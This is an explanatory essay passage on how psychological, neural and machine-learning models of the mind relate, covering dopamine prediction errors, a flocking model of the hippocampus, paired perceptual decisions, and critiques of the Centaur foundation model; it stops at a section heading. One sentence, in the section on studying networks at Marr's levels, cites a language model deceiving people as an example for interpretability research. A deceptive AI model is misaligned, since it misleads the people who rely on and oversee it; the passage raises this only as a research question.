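In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built this idea into a procedure called temporal difference learning. The learner has an estimate, *V*, of the total reward still to come, and at each step it calculates the reward prediction error:

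δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now).

Here *r* is the reward at this step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected, and the learner raises *V*(now) by a fraction of δ. If δ is negative, the learner lowers *V*(now).

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1, and let γ be 1. The monkey can't predict the light, so *V* is 0 until the light comes on.

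| | δ when the light comes on | δ when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After learning | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, but no juice comes | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) showed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that a monkey's dopamine neurons, cells deep in the brain that release dopamine, behave roughly this way. Before training, most of them fired a short burst when the monkey got juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light instead. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its usual rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons.

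Neuroscientists already knew that these cells were linked to reward, but a cell that only registered pleasant events would not go quiet when nothing happened. The equation explains why these cells do, and it also led to new predictions. For example, if two lights in a row normally come before the juice and an experimenter leaves out the second, the cells should go quiet when that light was due.

The link also let experimenters test the psychological idea by changing the brain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a 2013 blocking experiment in which researchers used light to make rats' dopamine neurons fire. The rats then learned about the second cue, which they would normally have ignored. So the dopamine signal can cause learning as well as accompany it.

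### Where the equation runs into trouble

In the equation, δ is a single number that depends only on amounts of reward. If an experimenter swaps the expected juice for another that the animal likes equally well, δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, yet some dopamine neurons respond to the change. Animals can also learn that one neutral event follows another when neither leads to a reward. In that case *r* and *V* are 0 throughout, so δ is too, but Dudhabhate and Costa cite experiments in which dopamine plays a part in such learning.

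Dopamine also rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects, although the original model predicts no error in that case. Defenders of the equation can explain this by assuming that *V* climbs so steeply near the goal that each step forward produces a small positive error. However, *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that whether the rise appears depends on the time between trials, which this assumption does not predict. In *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) concede that the original account is "probably too simple" and defend a revised one.

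In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues responded more radically by proposing a rival model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). In temporal difference learning, the animal learns to predict what will follow a cue, whereas in ANCCR it looks back after a reward to see which cues came before.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, designed an experiment to separate the two. Their mice smelled odour A on 40% of trials and got water after it three times out of four. On another 40% of trials nothing happened. The researchers then began giving some of the mice water on three quarters of these empty trials, with no odour beforehand. Other mice got the same extra water, but it followed a new odour, C.

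In both groups, water still follows odour A 75% of the time, but odour A now precedes only half of the drops of water, whereas it used to precede all of them. ANCCR connects the two figures with Bayes's rule. Water comes on 60% of trials and odour A on 40%, so the chance of water after A is 0.5 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.75.

The two groups nevertheless behaved differently. Mice that got unannounced water licked less in anticipation after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell. In mice that smelled odour C before the extra water, licking stayed the same and the dopamine response fell less. Temporal difference learning can explain this, because δ at odour A is the value of having smelled A minus the value of waiting between trials. Unannounced water raises the value of waiting, so δ at odour A is smaller. When odour C comes before the extra water, a mouse that smells nothing has less reason to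 expect water, so the value of waiting rises less.

This explanation depends on how the modeller represents the time between trials. The equation predicts no change in either group if the wait has no value, and a fall in both if the mouse can time the whole task perfectly. Qian and colleagues found a representation that gives the right answer. Neural networks that they trained by temporal difference learning developed a similar one, although it was not built into them, which makes the choice look less arbitrary. But supporters of ANCCR also have a reply, in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which suggests that the mice may have treated odours A and C as much the same. In that case, an odour still preceded every drop of water and there was little to unlearn.

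The strongest recent evidence for ANCCR concerns how fast animals learn. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that sugar water follows a tone, varying only the time between trials.

| Time between trials | Trials needed to learn | Trials × time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
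| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When rewards came up to ten minutes apart, the mice took about an hour and a half to learn, however many rewards they got. Leaving out nine trials in every ten didn't change the time they needed. ANCCR implies this pattern because an animal in that model updates its backward-looking estimate only when a reward comes. When rewards are rare, it has to learn more from each one to take account of the same stretch of the past. The pattern breaks down when rewards are an hour apart, where the pattern implies that mice should learn in 1.3 trials.

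Temporal difference learning allows such a pattern, since the modeller can choose what fraction of δ the learner uses, but it doesn't explain it. When Burke and colleagues put the rule into a temporal difference model by hand, the model fitted the mice's behaviour better. However, it still took more total time to learn when trials were further apart, and it got the dopamine responses wrong.

Other recent evidence supports the equation. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports work from the laboratory of Naoshige Uchida, who also worked on the odour experiment. Uchida's team stimulated cells in the striatum, a brain region, that become more active when an animal expects a reward. The dopamine neurons fired a burst and went quiet slightly later.

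That is enough to calculate a difference. Suppose the striatum's signal for *V* jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. At first the dopamine neurons receive 1 unit of excitation and no suppression, so their output is 1. A moment later the suppression arrives, and the output falls to 1 − 1 = 0. The neurons therefore fire a short burst when the light comes on, as in the monkeys. If the excitation is only 0.9 times as strong as the suppression, the output is 0.9*V*(next) − *V*(now), which is the equation without *r* and with γ = 0.9. The circuit responded this way even in mice that had learned nothing yet.

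The result doesn't settle the argument. Vijay Namboodiri, who works on ANCCR, told Mesa that it doesn't "totally rule out" his model, which also involves a difference between present and previous value. Another neuroscientist, Kauê Costa, pointed out that the team measured changes in the mice's facial expressions and had not shown that stimulating the circuit alters their choices. *Dopamine and learning*, a commentary by Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), discusses a study in which dopamine drove learning by signalling an error rather than simply by making the reward seem better.

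Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal difference framework substantially or to abandon it. One possibility they discuss is extending the idea of an error beyond value, so that getting a different juice than expected counts as an error even if it is equally good. We can fairly safely conclude that many dopamine neurons signal something close to a reward prediction error in simple tasks. Whether the brain learns by Sutton and Barto's procedure is much less certain, because a different procedure can produce the same bursts.

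### Breaking a cluster into neurons

With dopamine, researchers found an equation and some neurons that seemed to match. Researchers can also start with a psychological model and build a lower-level one that does the same job. In *A multilevel account of hippocampal function in spatial and concept learning*, Mok and Love (2023) did this with SUSTAIN, a model of how people learn categories from examples.

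SUSTAIN stores similar experiences together in clusters. Someone who has seen robins and sparrows may have one cluster for birds. When they first see a bat, they may take it for a bird, then start a new cluster when they learn that it isn't. Brain-scan studies had linked these clusters to activity in the hippocampus. But SUSTAIN usually needs only a few clusters, and the hippocampus has millions of neurons. If many neurons together make up one cluster, something has to make them all respond to the same things.

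Mok and Love suggest that neurons may coordinate by following local rules, as birds in a flock do. Each unit in their model responds most strongly to a particular combination of features. When the model is shown an object, the units that respond most strongly shift their combinations towards the object's features, and then towards the average of the group.

For example, suppose the object has size 5 and the three most active units prefer sizes 2, 4 and 6. If each unit moves halfway towards the object, they prefer 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, which average 4.5. If each then moves halfway towards that average, they prefer 4, 4.5 and 5. The gap between the smallest and largest preferred sizes has shrunk from 4 to 1, and after a few more objects of about this size the three units will respond almost identically. This process requires no information about birds or bats.

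Mok and Love hold that a lower-level model should reproduce everything the higher-level one explains. They tested theirs on six classic problems in which people sort eight objects, which differ in colour, shape and size, into two categories. In the easiest problem, a single feature determines the category; for instance, all the black objects go in one. In the hardest, changing any one feature moves an object into the other category, so people have to memorise all eight. The order of difficulty was the same for the model as for people. The model formed two flocks for the easiest problem and eight for the hardest, the same as the number of clusters SUSTAIN forms for each. Using several million units instead of 50 made little difference.

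The lower-level model also explains things that SUSTAIN can't, such as how people can lose neurons without forgetting what a bird is. SUSTAIN can't represent partial damage to a cluster, because its clusters have no parts. In the new model, a large flock keeps working after it loses some of its units. The second adjustment also protects the flock from random noise by pulling stray units back towards the others.

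When Mok and Love simulated an animal wandering around a square box, the units formed flocks that each responded to one part of the floor, much as groups of "place cells" in the hippocampus do. This organisation didn't appear without the second adjustment. They also split the units into a set with broad preferences, representing the front of the hippocampus, and a set with narrow preferences, representing the back. The model relied mainly on the broad set when a simple rule was enough, and on the narrow set when it had to memorise exceptions. Brain scans of people learning categories show a similar division.

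The evidence for flocking itself is weaker than this may suggest. Mok and Love designed the new model to behave like SUSTAIN, so its success with the six problems supports SUSTAIN's clusters at least as much as it supports flocking. Another way of coordinating neurons might produce the same behaviour. The link to brain scans is similarly limited, because a scan averages over far too many neurons to show how any of them change their preferences. Mok and Love therefore propose recording many neurons while an animal learns. If neurons do flock, the cells that first respond to a new object should become more alike each time the animal meets it.

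### Two people and a faint patch

Both of these links connect a higher level to a single brain. *Joint perceptual decision-making* (Abney, Dale and colleagues, 2014) discusses a case with levels ranging from two people's decisions to the sound of their voices. Bahador Bahrami and colleagues had shown pairs of participants two displays of six striped patches, each for less than a tenth of a second. In one display, a single patch had slightly stronger contrast than the rest. Each participant decided alone which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

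Three overlapping groups of researchers analysed these sessions. Bahrami's group looked only at the decisions and compared four accounts of what a pair does when it disagrees: toss a coin, follow the better observer, compare how confident each person is, or share everything each person saw. The account in which the pair compares confidence fitted the decisions best.

In their model, if the two people's sensitivities to contrast are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the pair's sensitivity is (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2. Two people who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. If one of them has a sensitivity of only 0.3, the pair reaches 0.92, so the better observer would do better alone. This is because the weaker observer can feel just as sure as the stronger one, and the pair doesn't allow for their difference in sensitivity. In the experiment, pairs whose members differed widely gained nothing from talking.

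The second group, led by Riccardo Fusaroli, transcribed the conversations of 16 pairs and found 35 kinds of expression for confidence, such as "I think I saw something". Pairs that settled on a shared set of these expressions gained more from working together, while those whose members copied all kinds of words from each other gained less.

The third study recorded only when each person started and stopped making sound, not what they said. Speech comes in bursts, and the bursts come in clusters, on timescales from fractions of a second to much longer. The more alike the two people's patterns of sound were, the more the pair gained. The second study shows that it would be bad advice to tell partners to match each other's words as closely as possible, but someone who knew only the third study might give that advice.

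Abney and colleagues describe two ways such studies can help each other. In top-down constraining, a pattern over a longer time provides the context for shorter events. For example, because Bahrami's group had found that pairs compare confidence, Fusaroli's group counted expressions of confidence separately from other words. If they had counted all words together, they would have found only that copying goes with worse decisions. In bottom-up scaffolding, researchers ask how events at a lower level make a higher-level pattern possible. A pair can compare confidence only if they have words for it, and they can exchange words only by taking turns to make sounds.

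The constraint clearly improved the research here. The scaffolding is less convincing, at least for sound. People need sound to talk, but that doesn't explain why similar timing should go with better decisions, and the third study found only a correlation.

Abney and colleagues acknowledge these limits, calling their paper a conceptual analysis and warning that adding levels without a good reason leads to "troubled eclecticism". They argue that a new approach should contribute information that the others don't, and that researchers should treat two approaches as rivals if they provide mostly the same information. They propose checking for this overlap statistically and by experiment, for instance by making one partner's display noisier and seeing what happens to the words and the timing.

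### Ways for one level to bear on another

The models in these three cases are related in at least four ways, and different evidence would count against each.

| Relation | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One model constrains another | Pairs compare confidence, so the words that matter should be about confidence | Pairs with no shared words for confidence gain just as much |
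| One model implements another | A burst followed by suppression turns *V* into an error signal | The error signal stays the same when the suppression is blocked |
| One model corrects another | Neurons respond to an equally good but different juice, so their signal isn't only about value | The animals turn out to prefer one of the juices |
| The models answer different questions | SUSTAIN predicts which categories are hard to learn, and the flocking model how much damage a memory can survive | Losing a few units changes which categories are hard |

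Findings at a lower level can also constrain models at a higher level. The dopamine recordings from Qian's mice, for example, narrow down what a mouse can be keeping track of between trials, which is a question about its mind.

Implementation is the hardest of these relations to establish. The lower-level model has to do what the higher-level one does, and the brain has to do it that way. The flocking model meets the first condition, but nobody has yet shown that it meets the second. For dopamine, many people treated the match between δ and the bursts as enough to establish both, until a rival model turned out to produce much the same bursts. Models that contradict each other, like those of the atomic nucleus, don't fit into the table until someone finds out which is wrong or where each applies.

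### Is knowing the relations enough?

Khalifa and colleagues give a general account of joining explanations, which they call understanding-based integration. It is based on Khalifa's principle that understanding improves as a person learns how correct explanations are related. The account doesn't require the explanations to be of the same kind, or all to describe mechanisms.

Mechanists often treat a psychological model as a sketch of a mechanism because it guides the search for one. Khalifa and colleagues reply that mechanisms also guide psychologists. By the same reasoning, a mechanism that does so should count as a sketch of a psychological model, which no mechanist would accept. It is simpler to say that the two are different explanations and that each helps people find the other.

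They picture the relations as arrows between explanations, and different arrangements of arrows lead to different predictions. In the pairs of observers, shared words and similar timing both go with better decisions. Similar timing might help people settle on shared words, which then improve their decisions. Words and timing might each help separately. Or something else, such as how well the two people get on, might produce all three. Someone who knows which of these is true can predict whether a pair that agreed on its words beforehand would do just as well by text message, but knowing only that words and timing both matter isn't enough.

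Khalifa and colleagues also suggest comparing two possible explanations with a method they call control-and-contrast. Researchers run one experiment with only the first factor present and another with only the second. For example, some pairs could type messages using an agreed scale of confidence, which removes the timing of speech. Others could talk with similar timing but without mentioning confidence. If only the pairs with the scale gained from working together, shared words would be the better explanation. If neither group gained, the benefit would probably require both factors, and if both groups gained, the test would be inconclusive.

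This test doesn't work for every relation in the table. In Mok and Love's model, a cluster is a flock of units, so removing the flock also removes the cluster. To test whether one thing implements another, researchers have to change a part and see whether the whole changes as the lower-level model implies.

A critic could object that this only lists explanations side by side and draws arrows between them. Mok and Love complain that neuroscientists already have "a disconnected patchwork of theories", and adding arrows might not improve it much. A student could memorise "the striatum circuit implements the prediction error" and draw the arrow correctly in an exam without being able to use that knowledge.

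Khalifa has part of an answer, since on his account a person has to know a relation as a scientist would, not just memorise it. But a scientist could have excellent evidence that one thing explains another and still have no idea how. The objection is right about arrows that show only that one thing explains another. The student lacks the ability to work out how a change at one level would affect the other, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski equate understanding with this kind of what-if reasoning.

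People can begin to do this with the dopamine circuit. If γ is the strength of the excitation divided by the strength of the suppression, a drug that slightly weakened the suppression should raise γ. Later rewards would then count for more, and the animal should be willing to wait longer for them. Mesa reports that the balance between excitation and suppression may explain why some animals are more impulsive than others, though nobody has confirmed it. The three studies of pairs don't yet allow anything similar. For example, a reader can't use them to work out how the rhythm of a conversation would change if one partner's screen became blurred.

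## Does accurate prediction of behaviour amount to understanding a mind?

The simplest way to find out how a blurred screen affects a conversation is to blur the screen and record what happens. A researcher who did this for every possible change could predict what people say from a very long list of results, without any theory of conversation.

### A table of every choice

Suppose a woman has ten goes on a pair of slot machines, each time choosing one machine and seeing whether it pays. Suppose also that a psychologist has a lookup table that always correctly gives her next choice, whatever the choices and payouts so far. Each go has four possible outcomes, since she can choose either machine and it may or may not pay, so the table has one row for the first go, four for the second, sixteen for the third, and 349,525 for all ten.

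The psychologist can use the table to answer some what-if questions. For example, he can look up what she would have done on the fourth go if the left machine hadn't paid on the third. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard, he understands something about her choices. But he can't use the table to predict what she would do on an eleventh go, with a third machine, or after taking a drug that weakened her dopamine signal. He could add the eleventh go, but that would take another 1,048,576 rows, and someone would have to find out what she would choose in each.

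Now suppose he notices that the whole table follows from one rule. She keeps an estimate of how often each machine pays, moves it a fifth of the way towards each new result, and picks the machine with the higher estimate. He can apply this rule to an eleventh go or a third machine. Its predictions there may be wrong, but he can check them. He can also work out what she would do if she learned twice as fast.

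The rule and the table make the same predictions about the ten goes, so we can't tell them apart by testing their accuracy on those goes. We have to change something to see how they differ.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to build one model that predicts people's choices in any psychology experiment that researchers can describe in words. They collected 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, to predict each person's next choice, and named the result Centaur.

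Centaur gives every possible choice a probability. Its score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, with 0 for perfect prediction and 0.69 for giving two options equal probability.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
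| A familiar game with flying carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject missing from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | No comparison |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments. Binz and colleagues could also predict people's brain scans better from Centaur's internal activity than from Llama's, although they hadn't trained Centaur on scans.

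The comparison put the specialised models at some disadvantage because each had one set of parameters for everybody, whereas psychologists normally fit such a model to each person separately. With three slot machines, guessing scores 1.10, so a model that scored 0.98 was only slightly better than guessing, and beating it doesn't prove much.

Still, Centaur is more than a lookup table, because it made good predictions about people it had no records of and about games with a new story or an extra option.

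### Predicting a player and playing the game

Suppose the left machine pays 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and after 50 goes they swap without warning. A woman plays the left machine for 53 goes, realises that something has changed, and plays the right one for the remaining 47. Someone who always predicts that she will repeat her last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 goes after the first. The one wrong prediction is for the go when she switches, and the experiment was designed to study that switch. A player who followed the same rule and always repeated their last choice would never switch.

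Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore tested Centaur both ways. They had it predict another player's choices, then play by itself with its own earlier choices as the record. In a game like the one above, Centaur predicted better than Llama but played less like a learner. In some of its 32 runs it stuck with the left machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The player it had to predict was a simple learning rule, not a person, so this part of the study is only indirect evidence about how Centaur compares with people.

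They also used a game in which players have either one free choice or six. People with six choices left try the less familiar machine more often, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices in this game about as well as a specialised model, but when it played, the number of choices left didn't affect its behaviour as it affects people's. Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite for the same game. In their simulations, Centaur explored about as much as people do and earned an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8. The two teams measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict, and they agree that playing is a harder test than predicting.

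Other critics looked for ways to make Centaur behave as no person could. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news article on the site Kritik Bakis, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in a millisecond.

These tests are far from anything in Centaur's training data, so its failure isn't surprising. But a psychologist who knows Baddeley's model of working memory knows without testing anyone that people can't recall 256 digits, because the sounds would fade before the inner voice could refresh them all. Someone who has only Centaur can't tell which of its answers to distrust.

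Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur's method rules out no pattern of behaviour. Every serious theory of memory rules out people remembering long lists better than short ones, or remembering things better as time passes. If people behaved that way, researchers could train Centaur on the results and it would fit them just as well. Centaur also has about 7,000 parameters for every choice it learned from, so it is hardly a compressed description of those choices.

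This complaint about the method is fair, but the finished model makes definite predictions, and some have been right. For example, people watching simple games can often guess a human player's next move, but they do badly when the player is a program with similar statistics. Centaur showed the same pattern, correctly predicting 64% of human moves and 35% of the program's. So the model's predictions can be tested, but their success doesn't support any particular theory of why people behave as they do.

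Bowers and his colleagues conclude in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that successfully predicting something doesn't imply explaining it. Marcel Binz largely accepts this. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and that he hopes it will serve as a benchmark for new theories.

### Does Centaur use the task?

People often repeat their choices, so a model can predict them fairly well from past choices without information about the options. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could predict choices better than specialised models even when they removed all description of the task from its input.

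Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tried something similar on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the list of past choices, it beat them on two. When they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, Centaur kept predicting people's actual choices. Liu and Ding concluded that it doesn't understand instructions.

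The last test doesn't show this. Centaur is built to predict what participants will choose, and the record showed them often choosing something other than J. If someone has ignored an order fifty times, it is sensible to predict that they will ignore it again. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur predicted less accurately after each of their changes, so it was using some of what they removed. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's makers had not answered questions about the study by the time the article was published.

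In August 2026, Oh and Gobet reported a more thorough version of these tests in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained smaller models on Centaur's data, removed different parts of the text in 27 experiments, and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained. For example, if guessing scores 0.693 and a model scores 0.493 with the full text (lower is better), its advantage is 0.2. If it scores 0.525 without the instructions, its advantage falls to 0.168, or 84% of the original.

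| What the text contained | Advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Past choices, with phrases like "some points" in place of the details | −12% |
| Past choices only | −26% |

So these models depend heavily on what the participants saw and what happened after each choice. Past choices alone are enough to predict behaviour in a few experiments, including two that Xie and Zhu used, but not in most.

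The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Losing information alone shouldn't make a model do worse than chance, because it can still guess. Some of the drop probably comes from text full of phrases like "some points", which is unlike anything in the training data. But a model that didn't use the details would have done just as well without them.

Oh and Gobet also tested whether shuffling the order of earlier trials changed the models' predictions. In one experiment, people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The trials were independent, so their order shouldn't matter, and shuffling hardly changed the predictions. This is like checking that Marr's cash register charges the same for milk and bread in either order. In another experiment, people chose between money now and more money later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. Order should matter in that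 case, and shuffling did change the predictions.

Centaur has done reasonably well on a subject far from its training. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, used it to predict how people answered questions about computer code in nine published studies. It beat Llama in seven of them, with an overall score of 1.63 against 1.85 (lower is better), and relied less than Llama on each person's earlier answers. Part of its lead probably came simply from having learned that answers in experiments are often a single character.

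### From a good fit to a mechanism

Even if a later model passed all these tests, it might still work quite differently from a person, just as a clock with hands and a digital clock can show the same time using different mechanisms. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) explains this in Marr's terms, saying that the model and the person may solve the same problem with different procedures.

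Shah and colleagues describe four steps for comparing a language model with people. Researchers have to turn the experiment into input the model can process, decide which feature of its output corresponds to which human measurement, and check how well the two match. Then they compare several models, or versions of one model with parts removed, to see which features of the models the match depends on.

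How well a model matches people can depend on which of its features researchers compare with human behaviour. They often assume, for instance, that people take longer to read a word when a model gives it a lower probability. But different models give the same word different probabilities, and larger models aren't necessarily better at predicting reading times. A poor match may therefore mean that the model works differently from people, or only that word probability was the wrong feature to compare with reading time.

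Shah and colleagues also warn against relying on averages, because a few conditions in an experiment often matter more than all the rest. The slot-machine player's single switch is an extreme case.

Oh and Gobet are more pessimistic about models like Centaur, which they say "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". Shah and colleagues think that such a model could help explain people's behaviour if comparisons showed which of its parts made it match that behaviour. The two views are compatible, because Oh and Gobet removed parts of the text, not parts of the models. Their experiments therefore show which information the models use but not how they use it.

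*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects on more philosophical grounds that Centaur's supporters take functionalism for granted, which is roughly the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. But even a functionalist shouldn't infer that Centaur thinks as people do just because its answers match theirs. Functionalists care about how a system's inner states affect one another as well as about its behaviour, and a lookup table can give all the right answers without any such states.

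The astronomer Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions quite accurately with a system of circles on circles, although the planets don't move that way. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, use this example to argue that even perfect prediction wouldn't be an explanation. They warn that scientists who replace a brain with a network that predicts it may only have exchanged one black box for another of similar complexity.

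Researchers can either use a black box like this to find a simpler theory and then put the black box aside, or try to understand how it works.

### Using a model to find a simpler theory

Part of what people do is unpredictable. Suppose that in some situation people choose A 70% of the time, and nothing we could measure would tell us when they will choose B. The lowest possible score, which is the best, is then 0.61. A theory that scores 0.65 can improve by at most 0.04, and one that scores 0.61 can't improve, even though its score is above 0. Psychologists call this limit the noise ceiling. They rarely know its value, and Oh and Gobet propose using models like Centaur to estimate it.

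Oh and Gobet found that a very small model is enough for this. They trained fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. For new participants in familiar experiments, fine-tuning improved scores by 0.188 on average, and using a 14-billion-parameter model instead of a 0.6-billion-parameter one added only another 0.019. When they let fine-tuning adjust enough parameters, the 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their copy of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times larger.

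The eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on familiar experiments, but between 0.788 and 1.033 on 18 experiments that weren't in the training data. The larger models did better on these new experiments, and only three of the fourteen models beat the best model without fine-tuning. Oh and Gobet therefore trust their ceilings only for the kinds of experiment the models learned from.

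Even there, "ceiling" is a slightly misleading word. If a network scores 0.62 and a theory scores 0.65, the theory misses something that the network has predicted. But a network that does no better than a theory doesn't show that the theory is complete, since a better network might predict more. Models of very different sizes got nearly the same scores, which suggests that they are close to the limit, though Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the training method could also be what limits them.

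A gap in predictive accuracy between a theory and a network is most useful when researchers examine the individual choices that produce it. In an example from Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively, and they knew which experts were more reliable. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. On a measure where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

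Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In each case, the person had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting the positive ratings and trusting the best experts.

For example, suppose that of four experts, only the most reliable likes product A, and the two least reliable like product B. If we count ratings, B wins by 2 to 1. If each expert counts half as much as the one ranked just above, A gets 1 and B gets 1/4 + 1/8, or 0.375. Averaging the two methods gives A 1 and B about 1.19. B's lead is so small that we should expect many people to choose A.

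The researchers used Centaur as a guide to find the new rule, which scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur. Anyone can use the rule without a computer to work out what would happen if the best expert changed their mind, or if people trusted all the experts equally.

Comparing Centaur to a telescope answers much of the criticism that it explains nothing, since a telescope doesn't explain anything either. But the experiment in which Centaur worked as an instrument was of a kind it had trained on, where its predictions are most reliable. Researchers may not always need such an instrument. Oh and Gobet mention GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes candidate theories as short programs. These programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best theories that people had written.

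A large network may also predict some behaviour better than any short rule can. Researchers who want to know how the network makes those predictions would then have to study it.

### Understanding the network itself

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) proposed studying trained networks at Marr's three levels, as neuroscientists study brains. One example is a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. After showing that the model completes sentences grammatically, researchers still have to find the procedure it uses and the units that carry it out.

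A model that completes "The keys" with "are" might have identified the subject as plural, or it might have matched the verb to the nearest noun. We can tell which by trying "The keys to the cabinet", because the first procedure still gives "are" while the second gives "is". Researchers who suspect that certain units store whether the subject is plural can then change those units and see whether the verb changes too.

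He et al. thought that most research on neural networks had concentrated on the lowest level and neglected the top one. If researchers want to find out how a language model deceives people, for example, they should first say what would count as deception by such a model and what the deception achieves. Otherwise they won't know whether the units they have found are the right ones.

Serre and Pavlick describe a result that shows why the levels need separate study. Researchers trained networks on simulated orbits that followed Newton's laws. The networks predicted the orbits very accurately but failed at related physics problems, so they apparently made their predictions without using those laws. Someone who knows Newton's laws can work out that if a star were four times as heavy, a planet in a circular orbit at the same distance would go round in half the time. A network can predict every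 orbit in its training data and still be unable to answer questions like this.

The orbit test supports He and colleagues' warning that success at a task doesn't reveal the procedure used. It is weaker evidence for their proposal as a whole, because failing at related problems shows that the networks didn't use Newton's laws but doesn't show what they did instead. Similarly, Oh and Gobet's shuffled trials show that the models treat independent trials as independent but don't show how they do it.

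Researchers have some methods for finding out how a model produces its behaviour. Serre and Pavlick describe experiments in which researchers changed a language model's answers by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. One pattern made the model respond to "good" with its opposite, "bad", and another made it respond with the Spanish "bueno". The same patterns worked in other contexts, so they seem to be part of how the model represents relations between words. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), Mariya Toneva similarly suggests studying AI models as biologists study laboratory animals, by altering them and observing the effects.

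Before this understanding of a network can help explain a mind, researchers have to find out whether people's brains do the same thing. Serre and Pavlick propose testing this with recordings of brain activity. If brains represent opposites as the language model does, the difference between a person's brain activity for "good" and for "bad" should resemble the difference between their activity for "hot" and for "cold". If it doesn't, the researchers will have learned how the model finds opposites but will need another account of how people do it.

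## Does understanding a mind require more than models of it?

Suppose recordings showed that people's brains find the opposite of "good" the same way the language model does. We would then know something about how a woman came up with the word "bad" when she complained about her neighbour. We might still not know why she thought he had behaved badly, or what her anger felt like. Some philosophers think no model of the brain or behaviour could explain these things, and others think minds cannot understand themselves.

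### Seeing someone's reasons

Philosophers use the German word *Verstehen* ("understanding") for understanding people by seeing things from their point of view. In the late nineteenth century Wilhelm Dilthey argued that history and the other human sciences depend on it, unlike the natural sciences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), later defenders of this tradition would say that a psychologist could chart exactly how Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears depended on each other and still not understand how the world looked to him.

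The sociologist Max Weber gave Verstehen a more modest role. In *Definition of Sociology* (reprinted in 1994), he describes sociology as interpreting people's actions in order to explain what causes them. When we see a man chopping wood, we know what he is doing but not why. He may be earning a wage, stocking up for winter or working off his anger. Each of these explanations makes sense, so making sense isn't enough to show that one is right. We could test the first by seeing whether he stops when nobody pays him.

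Weber applied the same standard to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins buy the same amount but one contains more silver, we can easily see why people would keep that one and spend the other. But we need records of coins disappearing from circulation to know that people did this.

He also thought that imagining oneself in another person's place helps greatly but is not essential, since "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar".

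### One mind as a model of another

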